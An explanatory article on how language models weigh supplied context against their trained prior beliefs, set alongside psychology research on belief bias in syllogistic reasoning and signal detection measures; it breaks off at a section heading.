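# Measuring when language models follow supplied context and when they follow their own prior beliefs

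## What does it mean for a model to follow its context or its own beliefs?

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict how text continues by training on a large collection of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. When a person asks an assistant a factual question, the answer can come from text the person supplied with the question or from what the model learned in training. Both usually lead to the same answer, and AI researchers measure what happens when they don't. Psychologists have long studied a similar conflict in people, who find it hard to judge an argument on its merits when they already have a view about its conclusion.

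*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example prompt "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France?" If a model answers "London", the statement in the prompt controlled the answer. This doesn't show that the model would answer "London" in any other conversation, and it may have treated the prompt as a reading exercise. An answer of "Paris" shows that the model's training outweighed the statement in the prompt. A model can also reply that the capital is London according to the prompt but Paris in reality, and the researcher then has to decide how to score that answer.

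### How a model comes to have prior beliefs

In training, the model predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual word and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model learns facts as a side effect, because giving "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" improves its predictions.

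*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) tracked this process by inserting passages with particular facts into the training of OLMo-7B, an open model, and measuring the probability that the model gave to the right words. The probability jumped when the model trained on a passage and fell again while it trained on other text. Knowledge built up from many small gains, each followed by some forgetting, so repetition matters a great deal. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the more often a fact occurs in the training text, the more reliably a model recalls it, and that this pattern appears early in training. In the experiments of *LMEnt* (2025), models kept learning and losing facts throughout training. Because training text mentions the capital of France so often, a model's belief about it should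 be much harder to change with supplied context than its belief about who directed a little-known film.

A model's *prior belief* is the answer it gives consistently when the context contains nothing relevant to the question. Papers also call this parametric knowledge, or memory. Consistency matters because a model will answer almost any question, even if it has to guess. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) counted something as a model's belief only if the model gave the same answer under every rewording of the question and also rejected the contrary answer. They argue that a single yes-or-no question is not enough because models tend to agree with whatever the question suggests. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, also relies on agreement across related questions.

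"Belief" here does not imply consciousness. Whether the word is useful is partly an empirical question, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested it. The study gave each model 16 differently worded requests about the same case, such as how likely a patient is to have kidney disease, whether to test the patient, and whether to take a bet on the result. It inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. They did much worse for weaker models. This is decent evidence that attributing beliefs to strong models helps predict their answers, though the study covered judgements about uncertain cases described in the prompt, and memorised facts like capitals may behave differently.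 The paper leaves open whether models have beliefs in the full philosophical sense.

### Context, and why it disagrees with training

*Context* is everything that people or software supply to the model when it is used: instructions, documents, search results and earlier turns of the conversation. Reading the context does not change the model's parameters. A *knowledge conflict* occurs when a statement in the context contradicts the model's prior belief.

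Such conflicts also occur outside experiments. Facts change after training ends, and the survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists updated information as a prevalent cause. For example, a model trained before an election may be given news stories that name the new prime minister. Documents also contain errors. *ConflictBank* (2024), a collection of test cases, adds words with more than one meaning, as when a passage gives Atlanta as the capital of Georgia and the model's answer is Tbilisi. In novels and hypotheticals ("suppose France had moved its capital to Lyon"), the writer departs from the facts on purpose and the reader knows it. Some people also plant false statements in web pages or messages to mislead the model or its user.

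A model should follow the context when its own knowledge is out of date, and its prior belief when the document contains misinformation. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, criticise existing remedies for ignoring this difference, and consider a blanket preference for either source undesirable. Both cases can look identical in the prompt, however, with one sentence contradicting what the model would otherwise answer.

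How often conflicts occur depends on the model as much as on the documents. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) asked three models questions without any document, then compared their answers with those in the documents that belonged to the questions. On a set of questions about news stories, the answers of Llama2-7B, a small model by today's standards, conflicted with the document in 82 percent of cases. On a set of questions paired with search results, the answers of the larger Mixtral-8x7B conflicted in 14 percent. The models are old, and the exact shares will have changed. Some of the conflicts were also probably wrong guesses, which a stricter requirement that the model answer consistently would remove.

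The usual measure is the *context-following rate*, the share of knowledge conflicts in which the model gives the answer stated in the context. Du and colleagues compute it as

context-following rate = C / (C + M)

where C is the number of answers that agree with the context and M the number that agree with the model's memory. Answers that match neither drop out. Suppose a model faces 100 conflicts and gives the context's answer in 60, its own earlier answer in 30, and something else in 10. The formula gives 60/90, or 67 percent, whereas a researcher who keeps all 100 cases in the denominator reports 60 percent. Rates from two papers are comparable only if both treat the leftover answers alike.

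Du and colleagues first check that the London sentence conflicts with what the model already believes. They ask the model, without that sentence, whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is, and they keep the item only if the model answers "yes" to Paris and "no" to London. They then put the sentence in front and ask both questions again. The model has followed the context only if both answers flip. Asking both questions guards against a bias they observed in their experiments, where models favoured "no" whatever the question.

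### Factual, counterfactual and fictional contexts

A *factual context* is a text that is true of the real world, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia". A *counterfactual context* states something false about real people, places or things, as the London sentence does. A *fictional context* is about invented people, places or things, so the model has no specific prior belief about them. An example is "The Ondari River rises in the Kelmet hills and reaches the sea at Port Sarn."

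Whether a text is true is separate from whether it conflicts with the model's prior beliefs. A true report of last week's election can conflict with what the model learned in training. The sentence about where the Ondari River rises conflicts with nothing, because the model learned no other answer. A test that uses only invented material therefore measures whether a model can read and use a text, but provides little evidence of whether the text can overcome a belief. Invented material can still conflict with general knowledge. A sentence describing the Ondari as flowing uphill would conflict with what the model has learned about rivers.

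Famous fiction is an awkward case because models learn about it even though it isn't real. Hogwarts appears often in training text, so a story that moves the school to Brazil contradicts something the model has learned. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) separates known fiction such as Hogwarts from entities invented for the study, such as the Ondari River.

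Counterfactual contexts also differ in how much of what is known they contradict. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant false facts in models, ranging from a changed account of a golfer's 2022 decision, which could easily have gone the other way, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The golf claim contradicts a few news reports, while the gravity claim contradicts most of physics.

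### The parallel with belief bias

An *argument*, in the logician's sense, is a set of statements, the *premises*, that someone offers in support of another, the *conclusion*. A *syllogism* is a short argument with two premises:

> All mammals can walk.
> Whales are mammals.
> Therefore, whales can walk.

The argument has *validity*, meaning that if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true. But its conclusion has low *believability*, meaning that it fits badly with what the reader already believes. Validity and believability are independent, so an invalid argument can also have a believable conclusion. *Belief bias* is the tendency to judge whether a conclusion follows by whether one already believes it, as many participants did in a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues. Someone who rejects the whale argument because whales cannot walk is judging whether the conclusion is true,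 not whether it follows from the premises.

For language models, the premises correspond to the context, and the believability of the conclusion corresponds to how well it fits the model's prior belief. We can rewrite the France prompt as an argument with "the capital of France is London" as both premise and conclusion. That argument is trivially valid but unbelievable, and a model that answers "Paris" resembles the person who rejects the whale syllogism.

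But the resemblance is limited. Logic determines whether the whale argument is valid, so calling it invalid is a mistake, but no comparable rule determines what a model should answer after reading a false document. The correct answer to "What is the capital of France?" then depends on which source the model is instructed to use, and Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, reversed many answers by changing only that instruction. A low context-following rate is therefore an error rate only if the user asked for an answer from the document alone. If the user wanted the truth, a *high* rate is the worrying result.

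A smaller mismatch is that the whale syllogism requires the reader to combine two premises, whereas the France prompt requires only copying a word. A person may answer a syllogism from belief because the reasoning is too hard, but a model that answers "Paris" is very unlikely to have found the sentence about London too difficult.

### Reporting, accepting and believing

A reader can report that a text contains a statement, accept the statement for the sake of a task, or believe it. Much of the confusion about what "following the context" means comes from not distinguishing these three.

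*Reporting* is the least demanding. If the question is "Which city does the passage give as the capital of France?", then "London" is correct, whatever the real capital is. Models nevertheless slip from reporting into fact-checking. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", to which the answer is always yes. When X was false, the models got 48 percent right, averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions. Adding an instruction not to check facts raised this to 81 percent. So in most of the failures, the models had read and remembered the sentence but were answering whether X is true, much as the biased reader of the syllogism answers whether whales walk.

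*Accepting* a statement goes further, because it means using the statement for something. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker says that to accept a proposition is "to treat it as true for some reason", and belief is only one such reason. In his example, Alice tells Bob at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass holds mineral water, but he doesn't correct her, since she mentions the drink only to identify the man. If they were discussing who could drive home, Bob would presumably go back to what he believes. A model does something similar when it plans a fictional president's day with London as the capital of France, then answers "Paris" when asked in earnest what the capital is.

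Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that a person can reasonably accept a proposition in one setting and not in another, and that this is more than supposition or pretence because the person acts on it. A person can also believe a proposition without accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes someone who believes that a ladder is stable but, because so much is at stake, does not accept it until after checking.

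*Believing* a statement means taking it to be true, and a belief persists after the task is over. Slocum and colleagues propose three tests of whether a model believes a fact. The model should use the fact in related work where nobody mentions it, keep it when challenged, and represent it internally like other things it treats as true. To test the false fact that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and defend its view in a debate with another model. When they supplied their false facts in a persuasive prompt, the model used most of them in tasks like the oven software. But it often dropped them under challenge, and its internal activity still distinguished them from genuine knowledge, so this looks like what Stalnaker calls acceptance.

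Sutradhar and Roger found much the same in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. When the ordinary version went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. They also translated the model's internal activity into words, and terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more strongly than when the prompt contained no false fact.

The answer "London" fits all three attitudes, so a context-following rate cannot by itself tell them apart. Doing so requires asking further questions or examining the model's internals, and even that may not settle the matter. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed role-play conversations to a Gemma model, including one in which an AI comes to describe itself as a god. The model's internal representation of what is factual stayed roughly stable for general questions but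 shifted for questions related to the conversation. Perhaps a long enough context can change what a model believes for as long as the conversation lasts. Alternatively, the representation may track what counts as true within the role-play, which would make the shift another case of acceptance.

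## What do experiments show about people whose beliefs conflict with an argument?

To reason from premises they doubt, people have to accept those premises, in Stalnaker's sense, during the task. Psychologists measure how well people do this by showing them short arguments and asking whether the conclusion follows. The usual design combines valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions, which gives four kinds of argument. Logic and belief support the same answer when a valid argument has a believable conclusion or an invalid argument has an unbelievable one. They conflict when a valid argument has an unbelievable conclusion, as in the whale syllogism, or an invalid argument has a believable one.

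### The 1983 experiment

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) popularized this design with *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, according to *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018). In the 1983 paper's first experiment, 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic read four passages written like newspaper articles, on police dogs, foreign aid, smoking and wealth. Each passage contained two premises among other sentences and ended by asking whether a certain conclusion followed. The students were told to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Each student judged one argument of each kind, each on a different topic.

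The smoking items combine two pairs of premises with two conclusions. The percentages show how many students accepted each kind of argument, across all four topics.

| Premises | Conclusion: some addictive things are not cigarettes (believable) | Conclusion: some cigarettes are not addictive (unbelievable) |
|---|---|---|
| No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | Valid: 92% accepted | Invalid: 8% accepted |
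| No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | Invalid: 92% accepted | Valid: 46% accepted |

The second row shows how the conflict arises. If nothing addictive is cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, then those cigarettes can't be addictive, so the unbelievable conclusion follows. The believable conclusion, that some addictive things are not cigarettes, doesn't follow, because both premises could be true even if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes.

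The most common error was accepting an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. Of the 24 students, 22 did this, the same number that accepted a valid argument with a believable conclusion. Rejecting a valid argument because its conclusion was unbelievable was also common, at 54 percent. Students were right 92 percent of the time when logic and belief agreed and 27 percent of the time when they conflicted. They still used logic to some extent, accepting unbelievable conclusions 46 percent of the time when the argument was valid and 8 percent when it was invalid.

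Two further experiments, with 64 and 32 students, found a weaker form of the same result. Students accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions 66 and 67 percent of the time, and valid ones 86 and 91 percent of the time. Validity therefore has some effect on how people judge conclusions they believe, and the exact tie in the first experiment probably understates that effect. One group in the second experiment saw only the premises, without the surrounding article, and showed the same pattern, so the result was not simply due to the articles distracting people from the argument.

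Evans and colleagues also recorded what students said as they worked. Students who talked only about the conclusion followed their beliefs most often. On about a quarter of the problems, students started from the premises and worked towards the conclusion, but even then they accepted 54 percent of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Whether a student accepted one barely predicted whether they accepted the other, so the students did not divide neatly into those who followed logic and those who followed their beliefs.

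A reviewer of the 1983 paper pointed out that a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so people might be rejecting an odd premise, such as "no addictive things are inexpensive", and not the conclusion. In response, the paper reports that 70 percent of the students who worked forward from such premises accepted the conclusion. Later researchers often avoid the problem by putting an invented word in both premises, as in "no boats are stamuses" and "some yachts are stamuses". People then have no prior beliefs about the premises, but they still have beliefs about the conclusion, "some yachts are not boats".

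### Why people accept bad arguments for things they believe

Theories of belief bias mostly try to explain why validity makes more difference when the conclusion is unbelievable.

On the *selective scrutiny* account, people look at the conclusion first. If they believe it, they accept it without checking the argument, and if they don't, they check whether the premises support it. Validity should then matter only for unbelievable conclusions. The first 1983 experiment found this pattern, but the next two did not. What the students said also fits the account poorly, because those who started with the conclusion should have gone on to the premises much more often when they disbelieved it. They did so on 31 percent of problems when they disbelieved the conclusion and 27 percent when they believed it. Stupple and Ball (2008), in *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, found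 more belief bias on complex problems and also count this against selective scrutiny.

The *misinterpreted necessity* account attributes the interaction between belief and validity to invalid arguments whose premises leave the conclusion open, neither guaranteeing it nor ruling it out. Both invalid smoking arguments are of this kind. On this account, people who don't fully understand that "follows" means "must be true" are unsure how to judge such arguments, so they answer from belief. If this is right, the interaction should disappear when the premises of every invalid argument rule out its conclusion. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues (1992) tested this in two experiments in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, and the interaction disappeared.

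They realised, though, that *mental model* theory could explain the same result. According to this theory, people reason by imagining a situation in which the premises are true and checking whether the conclusion is true in it. For the invalid argument in the second row of the table, a reader might imagine some cheap cigarettes that aren't addictive and some expensive addictive things such as whisky, so that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Because the reader already believes that conclusion, they stop there and never imagine the alternative in which the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes. A reader who finds the conclusion unbelievable keeps looking for a situation that would refute it. Belief should therefore cause the most errors when the premises fit several different situations, and few when they fit only one, because then there is no alternative to miss. Newstead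 and colleagues ran three more experiments, which supported this theory, and concluded that people do try to reason from the premises but stop early when they already believe the conclusion.

None of these accounts easily explains why more than half of the students in 1983 rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Scrutiny of a valid argument should reveal no flaw, a search for counterexamples should fail, and the premises do not leave the conclusion open. *Selective processing*, which Evans, Handley and Harper developed in *Necessity, possibility and belief*, can better explain these rejections because it lets belief affect reasoning at two stages. A quick judgement of the conclusion first inclines people to accept or reject it. They then search for a situation that confirms the conclusion if they believe it, or one that refutes it if they don't. With a valid argument, both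 searches support the conclusion, so any remaining effect of belief comes from the initial inclination. With an argument that leaves the conclusion open, either search can succeed, so the answer depends on which one the person makes. Belief should therefore have its largest effect on these open arguments, where the 1983 students made most of their errors. *When logic and belief collide* (Stupple, Ball and colleagues, 2011) reports that individual differences in response times also support selective processing.

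All four accounts imply that people tell valid from invalid arguments better when the conclusions are unbelievable. An older theory holds that unbelievable material makes the premises harder to keep in mind, which implies the opposite, but the 1983 results went against it. The apparent improvement may come partly from how researchers convert acceptance rates into a measure of reasoning. Trippas and colleagues examine this objection using signal detection theory.

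### What instructions change

In their third experiment, Evans and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that students had misunderstood the task. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a claim follows often wants to know whether to believe it. The researchers therefore told students to say "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage, and repeated the sentence at the end of the instructions. The students accepted 67 percent of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 66 percent under the milder wording of the second experiment.

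Longer explanations have had mixed results. In an experiment by Newstead and colleagues, instructions that stressed logical necessity appeared to reduce belief bias. *Debiasing by instruction* (1994) reports two failed attempts to reproduce this, one of them an exact replication. In its third experiment, elaborated instructions that did not specifically mention necessity did reduce the effect of belief. The paper reasonably concludes that elaborated instructions can weaken belief bias but do not remove it. Caravona, Macchi and colleagues are more optimistic in *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*. They changed the instruction only subtly, to communicate the task better, and accuracy improved strongly. They also note that earlier successes failed to replicate, so it would be worth replicating their result too.

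Teaching can also reduce belief bias, although the benefit may depend on how people give their answers. *Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes* reports two studies in which people learned the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are a better guide than small ones, and then evaluated everyday arguments. Belief bias disappeared when people wrote a justification of how strong an argument was, but remained when they rated the argument on a scale.

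In the syllogism experiments, people mostly resist a conclusion. Two experiments on *conditional inference* (reasoning from "if" statements), published in 2009, tested what happens when people doubt a premise. Participants drew fewer inferences from statements they disbelieved, whether or not the inferences were valid. This is sensible if nobody has told them to assume the premise is true, because a doubtful premise gives little support to any conclusion, but it is a bias if they have been told to assume it. The effect was equally strong with and without that instruction. It was slightly weaker in participants of higher ability, and a time limit reduced the number of inferences people drew but didn't change the effect of belief. A language model that has to answer from a document it takes to be false is in much the same position as these participants.

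Some of this may not be bias. If a valid argument leads to an absurd conclusion, one of its premises is probably false, and outside the laboratory it is often wise to reject both that premise and the conclusion. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, point out that theories which treat reasoning as a matter of probability don't need a sharp contrast between logic and belief. This is a good defence of people who doubt an argument with an absurd conclusion. It is a much weaker defence of the 22 students who accepted an invalid argument, because even certain premises would not have guaranteed the conclusion. It is also weaker when the experimenter has told people to assume the premises are true, though they may find it hard to set aside a habit that is usually useful.

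### Judging by logic or by belief on request

In both the selective scrutiny and selective processing accounts, people judge whether the conclusion is believable before they reason. Many psychologists go further and hold the *default-interventionist* view that belief supplies a fast, effortless answer by default, which slower reasoning may then correct. This view is supported by findings that belief bias increases when people have to answer quickly or hold something else in memory, and that people of higher cognitive ability resist it better. The main alternative is *parallel processing*, in which people start working out a belief-based answer and a logical one at the same time, and whichever is ready first interferes with the other.

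Handley, Newstead and Trippas (2011), in *Logic, Beliefs, and Instruction*, tested these views against each other by asking people to judge some conclusions by whether they followed from the premises and others by whether they were believable. Suppose the premises are "if it is raining then the street is dry" and "it is raining", and the conclusion is "the street is dry". The right answer is yes if people are judging logic and no if they are judging belief. The method resembles the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word like "red". Reading is so automatic that the word disrupts naming the ink colour, whereas the ink colour hardly disrupts reading the word. If belief is the automatic response, it should disrupt judgements of logic much more than logic disrupts judgements of belief.

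Across five experiments, whether a conclusion followed from its premises affected people's judgements of its believability more than its believability affected their judgements of whether it followed. In the later experiments, people also took longer to judge by belief than by logic. So a text can sway people even when they have been told to answer from what they know about the world. This error is the reverse of belief bias, in which people's beliefs sway their judgements of whether a conclusion follows.

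Howarth, Handley and Walsh (2015), in *The logic-bias effect*, repeated the task while some participants said a random digit aloud every second, which uses up working memory. If belief-based answers are effortless, this extra load should lower accuracy only on judgements of logic. In the first two experiments, it lowered accuracy on both kinds of judgement by similar amounts. In the second, overall accuracy fell from 88 to 80 percent. The third experiment grouped the questions into blocks, so that people no longer had to switch between the two kinds of judgement. This time the load lowered accuracy more on logic (93 to 82 percent) than on belief (85 to 79), and people judged by belief faster than by logic. This is closer to what the default-interventionist view predicts. But conflict between logic and belief still lowered accuracy more on judgements of belief (90 to 74 percent) than on judgements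 of logic (91 to 85).

These arguments were very easy, much easier than the ones about cigarettes. Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016) therefore varied the difficulty in *When fast logic meets slow belief*. In the first experiment, they gave 45 students arguments in two conditional forms, *modus ponens* (if p then q; p; therefore q) and the harder *modus tollens* (if p then q; not q; therefore not p). In the second, they gave 84 others simple and complex syllogisms. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when logic and belief conflicted.

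| Type of argument | Fall when judging by belief | Fall when judging by logic |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 30 | 24 |
| Modus tollens | 24 | 17 |
| Simple syllogisms | 14 | 18 |
| Complex syllogisms | 9 | 21 |

Conflict impaired judgements of belief more than judgements of logic with modus ponens, but the opposite was true with complex syllogisms. The differences in the two middle rows were not statistically reliable. Parallel processing predicts this reversal because people finish an easy inference, but not a hard one, before they have worked out whether the conclusion is believable. It also reconciles the 2011 results with those of 1983, because the complex syllogisms, including the one about yachts, have the same form as the arguments about cigarettes. When people judged the logic of these syllogisms under conflict, they were right half the time, no better than guessing. The evidence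 for the reversal is somewhat weaker than the table suggests, since it comes from comparing different people on different kinds of argument, and complexity did not reliably change the pattern within the syllogism experiment.

More recent work questions whether logic causes the interference. In a valid modus ponens argument, the conclusion repeats words from the premises, while in the invalid versions that these experiments used, it contradicts them. People might be responding to the repetition. To separate the two, Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, compared invalid arguments whose wording matches with invalid arguments whose wording doesn't. One matching argument is "if it is raining then the street is wet; the street is wet; therefore it is raining", which is invalid because a burst pipe would also wet the street. Among the 202 students,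 matching raised acceptance by an estimated 46 points, about as much as validity did (48 points). If logic caused the interference, the students should have found the conclusions of both kinds of invalid argument about equally believable.

They then taught the students why matching arguments of this kind are invalid. When the students judged by logic, the effect of matching fell from 81 points to 50. When they judged by belief, it fell from 46 to 37, which could not be distinguished from no change. The training only partly worked, since students got barely half of the test questions on these invalid forms right. The lack of a clear change in judgements of belief is therefore weak evidence on its own. The similar effects of matching and validity before training are more persuasive, and they agree with what Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues had argued in *Logical intuition is not really about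 logic*. *Are Logical Intuitions Only Make-Believe?* reported a similar result for a related claim, that people like valid conclusions more than invalid ones even when not asked about logic. In five preregistered experiments, this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for surface features of the wording.

If the matching explanation is right, the default-interventionist view can keep its claim that real logical analysis is slow. Its claim that belief comes first is still doubtful, because something in the wording of the premises affects people early enough to interfere with their judgement of what is true. The parallel view seems to me better supported, provided that the process running alongside belief is often a crude check of wording.

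### Individual differences

The traditional view is that able people resist belief bias because they have the mental capacity to override a first impression. *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues, 2018) cites some support from earlier work, in which instructions to reason logically improved accuracy only among people of high capacity. The paper's own experiments suggest that overriding first impressions explains at most part of this resistance.

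Thompson and colleagues gave 112 students syllogisms and either/or arguments to judge by logic or by belief, and ranked the students on combined measures of intelligence, numeracy, open-mindedness and performance on the *cognitive reflection test*, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5p, not 10p. When logic and belief conflicted, the lowest quarter of students did better judging by belief, while the higher-ability groups did better judging by logic. The ability to override beliefs would not explain this result by itself, because people who can suppress a belief at will should have no special difficulty reporting it. Thompson and colleagues conclude that for able people the logical answer is often the one that comes to mind first. Conflict still lowered accuracy in every group.

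A second experiment, with 224 students, used statistical problems instead of logical ones. A problem might describe someone who sounds like an engineer but comes from a sample of 995 lawyers and 5 engineers, and the students judged either by the numbers or by the stereotype. The pattern was the same. It also held for the half of the students who had about five seconds to answer once the whole problem was on the screen, which left little time for deliberate correction. However, these students missed the deadline on 27 percent of the problems, and the analysis excluded those answers.

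Other results link ability more to sensitivity to an argument's structure than to freedom from belief. In the second experiment by Howarth and colleagues, people who solved at least one cognitive reflection puzzle got 90 percent of judgements by logic right, against 85 percent for people who solved none, but the two groups performed almost identically when judging by belief. Howarth and colleagues also cite a study in which young children with better working memory and higher fluid intelligence gave *more* belief-biased answers, perhaps because applying relevant knowledge to an argument itself takes effort.

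It is less clear which ability matters. Ricco, Von Monteza and colleagues (2025), in *Inference complexity and the logic bias effect in conditional reasoning*, found that logic interfered with judgements of belief more in people disposed to think analytically and less in people with a large working memory. This may be because a large working memory helps people keep to whichever question the experimenter asked, while a disposition to think analytically makes the argument harder to ignore.

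## How can a pull towards belief be told apart from weak reasoning?

A person who accepts a bad argument for something they believe may not have noticed that it is bad. Or they may be as able as ever to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, but require less support when they already agree with the conclusion. An acceptance rate depends on both that ability and how much support the person requires. For about three decades, most psychologists tried to isolate the ability with a simple subtraction, but this method is unreliable.

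### The interaction index

The result of that subtraction is the *interaction index*. It is the gap between acceptance of valid and invalid arguments when the conclusions are believable, minus the same gap when they are unbelievable. The acceptance rates from the first 1983 experiment give

index = (0.92 − 0.92) − (0.46 − 0.08) = −0.38

Some papers subtract in the opposite order and report +0.38. In the order used here, a negative index means validity made more difference when people disbelieved the conclusion.

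Researchers understandably read this as a change in reasoning ability. Someone who cannot tell valid from invalid arguments accepts both equally often, so the gap is zero, and someone who always can has a gap of 1. Subtracting the acceptance of invalid arguments also seems to correct for people who say yes to everything. Researchers repeatedly found negative indices, which Trippas and colleagues describe as a basic finding that any theory of belief bias had to explain. According to Hayes, Heit and Rotello (2014), in *Memory, reasoning, and categorization*, memory researchers used a similar correction, subtracting the share of new items that people wrongly "recognised" from the share of old items that they recognised.

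The correction works only if a greater readiness to say yes raises acceptance of valid and invalid arguments by the same number of percentage points. This cannot always hold, because if someone already accepts 92 percent of valid arguments, that rate can rise by at most 8 points.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study perception and memory, is another way to separate ability from readiness. It assumes that the reader forms an impression, called *argument strength*, of how well each argument's premises support its conclusion. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but impressions vary, so some invalid arguments seem stronger than some valid ones. A graph of how often each strength occurs would show two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for valid arguments further to the right. The reader says yes whenever an argument seems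 stronger than a cut-off called the *response criterion*.

*Discriminability*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how widely each curve spreads. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the reader can only guess. The position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the curves is written c, which is negative for a lenient reader and positive for a strict one.

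Researchers estimate both from two acceptance rates. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of valid arguments that a person accepts, and the *false alarm rate*, F, is the share of invalid arguments that they accept. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. About 84 percent of a bell curve lies above the point one standard deviation below its centre. So if someone accepts 84 percent of valid arguments, their criterion is about one standard deviation below the centre of the valid curve, and z(0.84) is about 1. Similarly, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. Applying z to both curves gives the position of each centre relative to the criterion, and therefore the distance between the centres.

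### How the index misleads

Suppose a reader's discriminability is exactly 1 whatever the argument is about, and only the criterion changes.

| Criterion (c) | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (lenient) | 98% | 84% | 14 points |
| 0 (neutral) | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| +1.5 (strict) | 16% | 2% | 14 points |

If this reader is lenient about believable conclusions and neutral about unbelievable ones, the index is about −0.25. The example gives the reader the same ability for both, but a researcher would conclude that the reader reasons much better about unbelievable conclusions, and testing more people would only make the researcher more confident in this mistake.

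The size and direction of the error depend on the values of the two criteria. A reader who is neutral about believable conclusions and strict about unbelievable ones would have an index of about +0.25. If the criteria were −0.75 and +0.75, equally far from neutral, both gaps would be about 30 points and the index would be zero.

Real data can look much like the constructed example. *The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) reports figures from a 2010 experiment in which people accepted 86 percent of valid and 61 percent of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, and 68 and 32 percent when it was unbelievable. The index is −0.11. The formulas give similar values of d′, 0.80 for believable conclusions and 0.94 for unbelievable ones. The criteria are −0.68 for believable conclusions and 0 for unbelievable ones. If d′ were 0.87 for both, the difference in criterion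 would still produce more than half of the index.

Comparing accuracy when logic and belief agree with accuracy when they conflict has the same problem. Rotello and Heit show that this comparison depends only on how often people accept conclusions. If people accept more believable conclusions, they judge more valid arguments correctly, which raises accuracy where logic and belief agree, and more invalid arguments wrongly, which lowers accuracy where they conflict. With equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, the difference in accuracy therefore equals the difference between the acceptance rates for believable and unbelievable conclusions. In the 2010 figures, both differences are 23.5 percentage points.

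Rotello and Heit illustrate this with an experiment that used abstract arguments, which had no believable or unbelievable content. The researchers told one group that 85 percent of the arguments were valid and another that 15 percent were, although half were valid in both groups. When Rotello and Heit treated the first group's answers as "believable" and the second's as "unbelievable", accuracy was 74 percent where logic and "belief" agreed and 44 percent where they conflicted. By the same reasoning, the large gap in accuracy among the 1983 students measures how strongly belief affected their willingness to say yes, and provides no separate evidence about their reasoning ability.

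### What the 1983 table can settle

For the first 1983 experiment, the formulas give d′ ≈ 0 and c ≈ −1.41 for believable conclusions, and d′ ≈ 1.31 and c ≈ 0.75 for unbelievable ones. So the students were much more lenient about believable conclusions, and they also seem to have been unable to tell valid from invalid arguments for those conclusions.

The second result is fragile because both rates for believable conclusions are near 100 percent, where a small change in a rate changes z a lot. If one more of the 24 students had accepted the valid argument and one fewer the invalid one, d′ would have been 0.58 instead of 0. The same change around a rate of 50 percent would have raised d′ by only 0.21. If all 24 had accepted the valid argument, the formula would have given an infinite d′.

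The ceiling doesn't fully explain the apparent improvement in reasoning, however. In the second and third 1983 experiments, participants accepted about two-thirds of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and d′ was still lower for believable conclusions (0.67 and 0.90) than for unbelievable ones (1.43 and 1.63). Replacing the index with d′ therefore doesn't by itself remove the apparent improvement.

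The theory has two unknowns, d′ and c, and the table gives only two rates for each kind of conclusion. Some combination of d′ and c will fit almost any pair of rates perfectly, so the table cannot be used to test the theory's assumptions. One assumption is that both curves have the same spread. Another, when researchers pool answers from many people, is that those people are alike.

### The dispute over measurement

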